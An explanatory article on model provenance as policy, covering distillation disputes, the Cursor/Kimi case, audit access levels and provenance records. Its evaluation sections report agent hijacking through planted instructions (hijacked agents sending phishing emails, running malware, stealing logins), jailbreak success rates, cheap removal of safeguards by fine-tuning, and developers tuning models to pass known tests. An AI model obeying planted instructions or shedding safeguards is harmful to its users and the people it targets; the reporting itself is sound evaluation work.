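# Model provenance as a policy proposal, and how it relates to interpretability

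## What do "model provenance" and "interpretability" mean?

Model provenance is the documented origin and history of an artificial intelligence (AI) model: who made it, which earlier models it derives from, what data and training process produced it, and whether the file in use is the one its maker released. No single bill or regulation defines the term. Some proposals call for developers to keep records, others for disclosures to customers or regulators, and others for technical checks on whether those disclosures are true. Their supporters are motivated by safety, security, intellectual property and trade, and do not always mean the same thing by "provenance". Interpretability is a field of research that explains models by examining their weights and internal activity. Policymakers are interested in both because testing a model's behavior leaves much about it unknown.

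### How one model comes to have several origins

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights, the numbers that training fixes, determine what it computes. In pretraining, a developer starts from random weights and runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each position an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, then adjusts the weights slightly so as to reduce the loss

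$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the text that people actually wrote. Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, from corpora that run to trillions of tokens, according to evidence collected by Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey concerned with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

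A freshly pretrained model continues text but follows instructions poorly. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on additional data or tasks. They may supply examples of good answers, and may also use reinforcement learning, in which people or software score the model's answers and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so a company that wants its own model often starts from somebody else's, which is then the new model's base model. People also fine-tune models specifically to disable their safeguards, and Casper and colleagues (2026) report thousands of such open-weight text models.

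Distillation is a less direct kind of descent. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without needing to copy any weights. For example, the developer can send prompts to a commercial model over the internet, save the replies, and train a student whose internal layout has nothing in common with the teacher's. Students inherit traits from their teachers only through data, but they can acquire a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it, which researchers call subliminal learning.

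Two further operations change a model with little or no new training. Merging combines the weights of several models, in the simplest case by a weighted average,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This requires that models A and B have the same layout, and it tends to work well only when they share a base model. Compression makes a model cheaper to run. Quantization, its commonest form, stores each weight with fewer bits, say 4 in place of 16. The compressed model behaves much like the original, but the file is a different file.

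Suppose that a French company downloads an American base model and fine-tunes it on computer code, including thousands of solutions that a Chinese model wrote. The company then averages the resulting weights with those of a university's fine-tune of the same base model, and publishes a 4-bit version. There are several correct answers to where this model came from. Its weights descend from the American model by two routes, some of its behaviour came from the Chinese model, and its maker is French. The file that users run was created in the last step and matches no earlier file. This example is invented, but Casper and colleagues (2026) observe that open-weight models often result from many stages of modification and redistribution across several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to settle who is accountable when a model causes harm.

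### Five senses of provenance

*Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) defines provenance, in its general sense, as the record of the origins, history and transformations of data, models and decisions. People who write about policy usually mean something narrower, and it helps to separate five of these meanings.

One sense of "model provenance" is ancestry: which earlier models a model derives from, and by what steps. This is the sense closest to the one in Casper and colleagues' (2026) survey of open-weight risk, which has a section on "model provenance and forensics" that covers identifying a model and determining how it has been modified since release. The section describes watermarks that identify a model, statistical methods for inferring its parentage, and cryptographic proofs about its training. Casper and colleagues value these tools mainly for tracking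 models after release. They exclude data provenance because, in their view, it raises no problems specific to open weights. They also found that none of the technical reports for the ten most-downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025 (one per organisation) mentioned provenance techniques as a safety measure, though they caution that a developer may use a technique without mentioning it.

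In data management, "lineage" has another meaning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for the record of what happened to data, and keeps "provenance" for where the data came from and under what rights. The second sense of model provenance is the origin of the training data, including who collected it, by what method, under what licence, and who altered it afterwards. The motive for tracking this is often legal. The book discusses the provenance of training corpora through the lawsuits over them and describes governance without provenance as "legally indefensible". *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project, which documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets. Knowing a model's ancestry does not fill these gaps, because a company may know exactly which open-weight model it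 started from and have no access to the data behind it.

*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) defines model provenance as the history of how a model was built, trained and modified. The records it lists include the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose, such as the learning rate, rather than values learned in training), the source code, the execution logs and the software environment. *AI System Documentation* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes a proposal from a public commenter, Audit AI, that the minimum record should be whatever is needed to retrain the model, down to the random seed. Few outsiders could afford to retrain a frontier model, so at that scale the record would be useful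 more for inspection than for reproduction. It would also be only as good as the record of the data, because verifying the training steps is "hollow without credible claims about the *data*", as *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* puts it.

Legislators tend to use the term in a fourth sense, to mean who made the model and above all which country the maker is from. When the chairmen of two US House committees announced an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models, they named "model provenance" as a concern alongside intellectual property, cybersecurity and supply-chain risk (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). The committees' later report called for a ban on "PRC-developed AI models" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China) in federal information systems and in work on federal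 contracts, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. On its face, the phrase does not settle whether the ban would cover a model such as Composer 2, which an American company built on a Chinese base (Jones, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026). A rule about the maker's nationality therefore also needs to address a model's ancestry and specify how much foreign ancestry counts.

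Security engineers often use "model provenance" much more narrowly, to mean the integrity of the file. A hash is a short code computed from a file that, in practice, changes if anything in the file changes. The maker publishes the hash, a user recomputes it from the downloaded copy, and a match is very strong evidence that the two files are identical. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing AI systems inside companies, would require this check for model parameters, using the standard SHA-3 family of hash functions. The check doesn't show how the maker produced the file, so the hash still matches if the maker trained the model on stolen data or planted a hidden behaviour in it. A user who quantizes the model will break the match, even if the change is harmless.

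The same scheme shows how easily different senses of provenance get combined. It uses "verifiable provenance" to cover training data, model lineage, component dependencies and modification history, and it collects most of them into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up a system. This is reasonable for a company that wants one inventory of what it runs, but riskier for a legislator, because these claims require different kinds of proof. A hash can confirm a file's identity in seconds, but no comparable test exists for whether a developer has described its training data honestly.

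### Content provenance is a separate subject

Much policy writing about "provenance" in AI concerns content provenance rather than any of these five things. Content provenance means labelling a model's outputs so that people can recognise a synthetic image or trace a recording to its source. NTIA's *Standardize and Encourage Information Production* (2024) uses the word in both senses in a single passage: provenance can inform people about training data, and also about whether content is AI-generated and whether its claimed source is authentic. Its citations on content provenance include a comment from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that develops a labelling standard.

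A perfect label on a picture would show which model generated it but not how that model was made, and a complete training history would not help anyone recognise the model's pictures in a news feed. The two problems are easy to confuse because "watermarking" can mean putting marks in outputs, which identify content, or in a model's weights or characteristic behaviour, which identify the model. Researchers in technical AI governance, who build tools for carrying out and enforcing AI policy, treat these as separate problems. The taxonomy in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) has separate entries for verifying training data, for "proof of learning" (evidence that a particular training run produced a particular model) and for verifying AI-generated content.

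### What interpretability researchers do

As a model processes an input, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how the weights turn them into an output. One of the simplest tools is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations.

An example from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, shows what a probe is for. An auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users, giving conservatives and liberals the answers each would like to hear. The auditor could gather several thousand chats in which users reveal their politics, run the model on each, and save the activations at some layer as a vector $h$. The probe estimates

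$$p(\text{conservative} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where the auditor fits the vector $w$ and the number $b$ on some of the chats and measures accuracy on the rest. If the accuracy is high, the activations at that layer carry information about the user's politics. If the probe does no better than a coin toss, the auditor has some reason to think that the information is absent, and a model cannot tailor its answers to something it does not represent. Reading sample conversations could never support so general a conclusion.

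The inference is weaker than it may look. A simple probe can miss information that the model encodes in a more complex form or at a layer nobody checked. Even when a probe does find a user's politics, the model may not use that information. And if a user has stated their politics outright, a capable language model will almost certainly represent them somewhere, so finding nothing, the reassuring result, is what an auditor should least expect. Casper and colleagues (2024) themselves call such methods imperfect and still under active study.

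Some engineers use the word "interpretability" differently. For Vonderhaar and colleagues, it means insight into the patterns in the data, while "explainability" means insight into the workings of the model. They treat interpretability as a system requirement, complain that nobody can measure it, and propose to verify it by checking that the developers saved the right records. In their first experiment, they recorded the data, cleaning steps and fitted function of a linear regression, then followed the record in a spreadsheet and got the same line. But a regression on one variable is simple enough to work out by hand, and the record contains all of it. For models too complex to simulate this way, they rely on separate explanation methods, and they say outright that their approach supports these methods but does not replace them. So whether provenance can "verify interpretability" depends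 on which definition of interpretability is used.

### Behaviour, internals and history

An outsider can judge a model by how it behaves, what goes on inside it, and how it was made. The usual terms come from Casper and colleagues (2024), who classify audits by what the auditor may see. They took "black-box" and "white-box" from software testing and added "outside-the-box", which they define as access to additional information about a system's development and deployment.

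| Evidence | Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choosing | Run test sets, search for harmful outputs |
| Internals | White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, the ability to fine-tune | Probe the model, build stronger attacks, look for dormant capabilities |
| History | Outside-the-box | Methods, code, documentation, hyperparameters, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Examine data and methods, aim tests at likely faults |

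Gradients measure how an output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. Grey-box access covers the range between black-box and white-box access, where the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output. With what the paper calls de facto white-box access, an auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

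White-box access includes everything that black-box access allows, but outside-the-box access is separate from both. An auditor who has only the complete training records cannot query the model, and one who has only the weights cannot examine the training data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it yields concrete behavioural evidence about the specific system under audit. Documents may not match that system, since a developer can describe one model in good faith and deploy another. The paper also claims that the results of black-box testing are sure to reflect how the system would behave in practice, which seems too strong. Casper and colleagues (2024) point out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. They add that no finite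 number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions.

Historical evidence is most useful for deciding where to look. If the people who rated a model's answers during training were an unrepresentative group, an auditor has a reason to test for particular social biases. If the model has a known fault, the training data may reveal its source. Casper and colleagues (2024) cite dataset audits that found previously overlooked hateful and child-abuse material in widely used training sets. The quality of this evidence varies widely, since a one-page summary and a full set of training records both count as outside-the-box access.

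Outside-the-box access is also broader than provenance, since it includes information about how a company deploys a model and what the company's own tests found. Some evidence about a model's history also comes from its weights rather than from documents. A researcher with white-box access to two models can compare their weights to see whether one descends from the other, and doesn't need the maker's cooperation if both models are open-weight.

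## Why do policymakers want to know where a model came from?

In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention a base model, but within hours a developer who posts on X as Fynn had found one. According to VentureBeat, Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that displays the data passing between an application and the internet, and saw that Cursor was requesting a model named "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning.

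Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, quickly confirmed the connection, and the co-founder Aman Sanger said that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake. Moonshot said that it was proud to have supplied the foundation, and that Cursor had access through a commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. So Cursor had not stolen the model, although VentureBeat suggests that it may not at first have met the attribution terms in Kimi's licence.

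Robinson also said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Outsiders can't check the figure, and compute is a poor measure of what a model inherits. Moonshot did at least the first and broadest part of the pretraining, where most of the core knowledge comes from. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute because the model has to make many attempts at each task, yet a long run of it on coding problems might barely change the model's answers about Chinese politics. Fine-tuning that uses very little compute can remove a model's safeguards. A law that counted a model as foreign if more than some share of its compute was foreign would be easy to write, but a company could get under the threshold by training the model for longer.

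Fynn was also lucky that Cursor had not yet blocked this kind of interception for Composer 2, as it had for Composer 1.5 and soon did again. If an engineer had given the model a neutral name, outsiders would have had to rely on Cursor's word or on a statistical test of whether one model derives from another. Voluntary disclosure is least dependable when the answer would put buyers off, and Cursor had reasons to keep quiet. VentureBeat points out that Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion rested on the premise that it was an AI research company, and that its customers increasingly care about where their software's components come from.

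### The congressional inquiry

On 29 April 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, wrote to Anysphere and to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models in customer service. The chairmen asked about the companies' use of Chinese models, their reasons for choosing them and their contact with the makers, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models*. They later wrote to DoorDash as well.

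The phrase "model provenance" appears in the announcement of the inquiry, in a sentence about distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee accepted that distillation can be legitimate, but objected to doing it through fraudulent accounts, proxy networks or breaches of an American company's terms of service. On this view, Composer 2 was suspect both because its base model was Chinese and because the maker of that base was among the companies accused of distilling American models. The chairmen also argued that distillation is a safety risk, because a developer can use it to extract a model's capabilities and repackage them without equivalent safeguards.

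Six days earlier, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had issued a memo on the same subject. It described deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, mostly from China, to distil American models, and stated that models made this way were not really open. Around the same time, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) enjoyed the "governmental fist-shaking" but doubted that the administration's plan would scare any Chinese laboratory.

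In the foreword to their 20 November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) make their best argument for provenance rules, a practical one: a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin. Downloading is free, so usage often can't be measured by counting invoices. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) gives one of the few available figures. In August, 60 percent of American usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. But OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and its records leave out companies that run models on their own machines. A government therefore can't tell from market data how far its economy relies on Chinese models.

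The chairmen compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They argue that models are worse, because tracing derivatives is harder than locating a radio on a tower. They are right about tracing, but models look easier to replace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog's summary of part of the report, DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Mint reported that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk".

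The report's 12 recommendations include a model provenance standard, an AI bill of materials, the ban on Chinese models in federal work, and a similar ban for sensitive infrastructure functions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The bans depend on the first two, because an agency cannot exclude a model that it does not know it is running.

### The dispute over distillation

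Early in 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all accused outsiders of distilling their models. Anthropic gave the most detail, as the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April. It said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so no single account would necessarily look unusual. In September, the US security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA named those three developers along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They said that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

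Distillation is not illegal in itself. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the agencies' advisory recognised it as a legitimate and useful research technique. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief, therefore distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The training can be identical in both cases. The difference is whether the teacher's owner permitted it, and nobody can determine that from the student's weights.

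The simplest charge against the Chinese companies is breach of contract, because the American providers' terms restrict using outputs to train competing models. Theft of trade secrets is harder to establish. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that a distiller may learn more from coordinated accounts than an ordinary customer would, but that each answer is still of a kind a legitimate user could get. The trade secret claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained something private, such as the model's full chains of reasoning, but LawAI sees no evidence of that.

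CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still sees distillation as a strategic threat. American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights from theft, and distillation gets around those defences.

In November, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents gave a clearer picture of how common distillation from American models is. Khaleej Times published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples for fine-tuning a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the answers before training smaller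 Qwen models on them. Because these researchers published what they did, the documents are good evidence that distillation from American models is normal practice in China. They are much weaker evidence about the covert campaigns, and they do not show how much of the leading Chinese models' ability comes from distillation.

A central question is how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford takes the threat seriously but calls the size of the transfer unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that American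 laboratories have tightened their defences and hidden more of their models' reasoning, and that Chinese models could fall from three to six months behind the frontier to about nine. A wider gap would fit the American account, but Washington also tightened Chinese companies' access to advanced chips over the same period, which could have the same effect.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US Commerce Department officials raised it in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. The government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation for industrial uses and do not instruct anyone to distil American models. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised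 collection of its output begins.

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures by American companies are unlikely on their own to change the incentives for distillation, even if they raise the cost or lower the quality of the resulting models, and that broader policy might be needed. Part of the reason, suggested by a former Alibaba engineer's remark to Reuters, is that a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it many times, so even a much higher price per query may be worth paying.

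Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has mentioned broader tools such as sanctions and the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. By mid-November the government had not punished any Chinese AI company for distillation. Punishing whoever ran the accounts would require evidence about the accounts, but to exclude a model because of how its maker trained it, the government would need evidence that the extracted answers went into that model. A provider's logs don't contain that evidence because they don't track answers after they leave its servers. This is one reason people who worry about distillation have taken up provenance.

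### The plan to make companies disclose

On 18 November, two days before the committees published their report, Reuters reported that the Treasury and OSTP had discussed a milder measure, which would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use of the models without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration or would go through formal rulemaking. Press coverage to the end of November shows no draft rule and no decision to drop the idea.

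The plan as reported leaves open what counts as using a Chinese model. Airbnb, whose chief executive had already publicly called Qwen "fast and cheap", is an easy case. Cursor is harder. It is unclear whether Anysphere would have had to list Composer 2, given that most of the training compute was its own, or whether every company whose programmers use Cursor would have had to list it too. In March most of those companies could not have known they had anything to disclose. A duty on the last company in the chain works only if every earlier company passes the information along. Even the government might have struggled to comply. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

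Airbnb said that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses a limited number of Chinese models, all open-source and run through approved US-based providers. Global Times, a Chinese state-linked newspaper, printed Airbnb's reply alongside Chinese responses. The Chinese Embassy in Washington opposed "politicizing trade and technology issues". Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst in Beijing, told the paper that companies might abandon affordable Chinese models for more expensive ones without getting better service. He was criticizing the plan, but its supporters want something close to that outcome.

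It is uncertain how much companies would lose by switching from Chinese to American models. According to Uren, the House report says that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates models, found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. The two figures cover different models, and the price per token is different from the cost of finishing a task, because a model with cheap tokens may need more of them. Either way, a policy meant to get companies to stop using Chinese models makes sense only if those models carry risks that the alternatives do not.

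### Does the country of origin indicate risk?

Some objections to Chinese models are objections to Chinese online services. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), Moolenaar warned that Chinese AI companies could hand over data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere if their government asked. Analysts often cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist state intelligence work. This is a serious concern for a business that sends its customers' messages to a server in China. It doesn't apply in the same way to Airbnb, if Airbnb's account is accurate, because Alibaba does not receive the conversations when an American provider runs Qwen on its own computers.

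| Risk | Using the Chinese maker's online service | Running the weights in-house or with an American host |
|---|---|---|
| The maker obtains users' data | Yes | Not through ordinary use |
| Censored or slanted answers | Yes | Yes, unless later training removes them |
| Outsiders hijack the model when it acts as an agent | Yes, to a degree that varies by model | Yes, to a degree that varies by model |
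| The user strips out the safeguards | Difficult, because the maker controls the model | Cheap, for an open-weight model from any country |
| The maker raises prices or withdraws access | Yes | The existing copy still works, but new versions may not be available |

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek is the best-known evidence on the risks that remain wherever a model is hosted. The agency compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some its own. Some tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents based on American frontier models. In simulations,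 the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Hosting a model domestically therefore does not remove every risk to data, though in these attacks the data would go to the attacker and not to DeepSeek.

CAISI also tested jailbreaking, or phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

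These differences are large, but the comparison cannot show that they arise from the models being Chinese. All three Chinese models came from one developer. They were also all open-weight, while three of the four American models were closed, so the differences could reflect how companies release and protect their models. A test of nationality would need to include several developers from each country and compare open models with open ones. CAISI also has an interest in the results. Its announcement opened with the Commerce Secretary declaring that "American AI dominates", and the administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models. This interest does not justify rejecting the measurements, but it is a reason for other laboratories to repeat them.

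Later evaluations show how much Chinese models differ. GLM-5.2, from Z.AI, appeared more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated, but its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American reference models. CAISI added that anyone running an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards, even if they resist clever prompts well. The House committees estimate that doing so costs a few thousand dollars of compute. This danger comes from publishing the weights, so American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron share it, although the committees present it as a danger of Chinese models.

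Moonshot's Kimi K3 raises a different issue because it has weak safeguards and hackers can download it to attack anyone they choose. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested K3 in a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. CAISI reported that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. By these figures the American models are more capable attackers, but their makers keep the weights and can refuse or monitor requests. A notice on Airbnb's website would not protect the targets of an attack that uses K3.

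So is the country of origin worth knowing? Let $F$ be some fault in a model, $O$ the country it came from and $T$ the results of tests on it. For a buyer who already has the test results, origin adds information only if

$$P(F \mid O, T) \neq P(F \mid T).$$

The two sides are probably close for susceptibility to a known jailbreak, because a good test measures that fault directly. They could differ a lot for a fault that appears only in circumstances no tester has tried. The committees rely on this possibility when they say that Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren calls this part of the report "handwavy" and objects that any AI system might have security risks that are hard to detect.

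Uren is right that the possibility of a hidden fault doesn't by itself single out China. The committees need some reason to think one is more likely in a Chinese model, and they have a modest one. According to Bot Mutiny, the report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. An ordinary coding benchmark would miss this because its problems rarely mention such topics, but a tester who knew where the model came from might well have thought to include them. The finding doesn't establish intent, because training a model to avoid certain subjects could plausibly make its other work worse when they come up, as a side effect. CAISI's findings on DeepSeek do not include a deliberately planted backdoor.

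A reasonable buyer would therefore use a model's origin to choose additional tests, and would want to know the origin of both the base model and the seller. A label that gave only the seller's country would have marked Composer 2 as American, and nobody would have known to run those tests. DoorDash told the committees that it also takes precautions that don't depend on origin. It said it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks model files against their hashes, and accepts only secure file formats. Some less secure formats can run hidden code when a computer loads them.

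## What would a provenance record have to contain?

A buyer who chooses tests based on a model's origin needs to know which companies and earlier models shaped the model, and what each contributed. A record of all this would need roughly ten fields.

| Field | Question it answers | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Who is responsible for the model, and under which country's law? | Each company, for its own part of the work |
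| Base models and versions | Which earlier weights does the model start from or contain? | The company that fine-tuned or merged them |
| Teacher models | Which models wrote, translated or graded the training data? | The company that generated or bought the data |
| Datasets and sources | What did the model learn from, and who held rights over it? | Whoever collected the data; later users often can't |
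| Filtering | What did the developer remove from the data? | Whoever prepared the data |
| Code and settings | How did the training run work, and could someone repeat it? | The training team |
| Compute | How large was the run, and does it cross a legal threshold? | The training team; a cloud provider could confirm it |
| Order of steps | Which training came last and might have undone earlier training? | The training team |
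| Later modifications | Is this still the model that somebody tested? | Each company that changes the model, including hosts |
| Hash of the final weights | Is this the file that the record describes? | Anyone who holds the file |

No single company can fill in all ten for a model with several ancestors. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model has its own scripts, datasets and logs but not those of the base model's developer, which may itself have bought data from a contractor. A full record therefore has to combine records from several companies, some of which have no contract with the buyer.

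The base model field needs a version as well as a name. "Qwen" covers a family of models, and a fault in one may be absent from another. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) warn that developers reuse and abbreviate model names, and that a name alone should never be used to identify a model.

Teacher models are harder to identify. A company that prompts a commercial model over the internet never holds the weights, so it can't hash them, and the provider may update the model without renaming it. The most the company can record is the provider, the model's name, the dates of the queries and the prompts. It also has to decide what counts as a teacher. The Shanghai researchers who collected answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model should presumably list both. But any large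 corpus gathered from the web in recent years contains text written by unidentified models, and no developer can list all of those. A workable rule would require developers to list the models whose output they deliberately generated or bought, and to mark the rest as unknown.

A provenance record would have to give the order of the training steps, because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests and then trained on computer code may end up less safe than one trained in the reverse order, but a record that listed only the datasets would be the same for both.

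A provenance record needs to include dated modifications. *AI Bills Of Materials (AI-BOMs) And Model Provenance*, from the law firm Foley, gives the example of a factory whose AI inspection tool starts missing defects after the vendor updates the model. The cause could be corrupted training data, a tampered file or an outside service that the vendor never disclosed. Without an update history, the factory may be unable to work out which.

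### The record as a graph

A list of a model's ingredients leaves out how they were combined. PROV, a general standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body, addresses this by describing history as a graph with three kinds of node. *Entities* are things, such as a dataset or a file of weights. *Activities* are what people or programs did with them, such as filtering or merging. *Agents* are the people and organisations responsible.

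Labelled arrows connect the nodes. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity, and an activity *wasAssociatedWith* an agent. A separate arrow, *wasDerivedFrom*, runs from one entity to another, because an activity can use something that has no effect on its result. For example, a developer might test a model on a benchmark during training without training on it. The record of that activity should include the benchmark because the activity used it, but the model wasn't derived from it.

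The record for the invented French company, whose model had American, Chinese and university ancestors, might look like the one below. Letters stand for the main entities, and only the start of each hash is shown.

| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining | Text corpus, contents withheld | **A**, base model, version 2.1, hash 9c41… | American developer |
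| 2. Writing solutions | **T**, Chinese model queried online from 3 to 14 March; 50,000 programming problems | 50,000 solutions | French company |
| 3. Filtering | The solutions; a set of automatic tests | **S**, the 38,000 solutions that passed, hash 07be… | French company |
| 4. Fine-tuning | A; S; licensed code by human programmers; training script and settings | **F**, hash b6a0… | French company |
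| 5. Separate fine-tuning | A; mathematics problems | **U**, hash 41fd… | University |
| 6. Merging | F and U, with $\alpha = 0.7$ | **M**, hash d83c… | French company |
| 7. Quantization | M; conversion program, version 1.4 | **R**, the 4-bit release, hash e5d2… | French company |

A full version would add dates and compute to every row. Even this short one makes it possible to trace what reached the released file and by what route. Write $\Delta_F$ for the changes that fine-tuning made to A's weights in producing F, and $\Delta_U$ for the changes that the university made. The merged weights are then

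$$\theta_M = \alpha(\theta_A + \Delta_F) + (1-\alpha)(\theta_A + \Delta_U) = \theta_A + \alpha\,\Delta_F + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_U .$$

The result includes the American base in full, whatever value of $\alpha$ the company chose. The Chinese model influenced the weights only through $\Delta_F$, which also reflects the human programmers' code. A small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour, so no source can be said to account for 70 percent of the result.

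Some rows are much easier to check than others. An auditor who has F, U and M can redo the merge, which is simple arithmetic, and compare the result with the company's file. Redoing the quantization usually takes little compute too. To check row 4 directly, the auditor would have to repeat the training or rely on a cryptographic proof of it. Row 2 is harder still, because T is an online service and its maker may have changed or withdrawn it.

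### What hashes and signatures can show

A hash ties a record to one particular file, but offers little protection if anyone can edit the record. An attacker who replaces the weights can compute a new hash and paste it in. Version 2.3 of SPDX, a common format for software inventories, has this weakness because its files carry no signature, according to *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from C2PA, the coalition behind the labelling standard for media.

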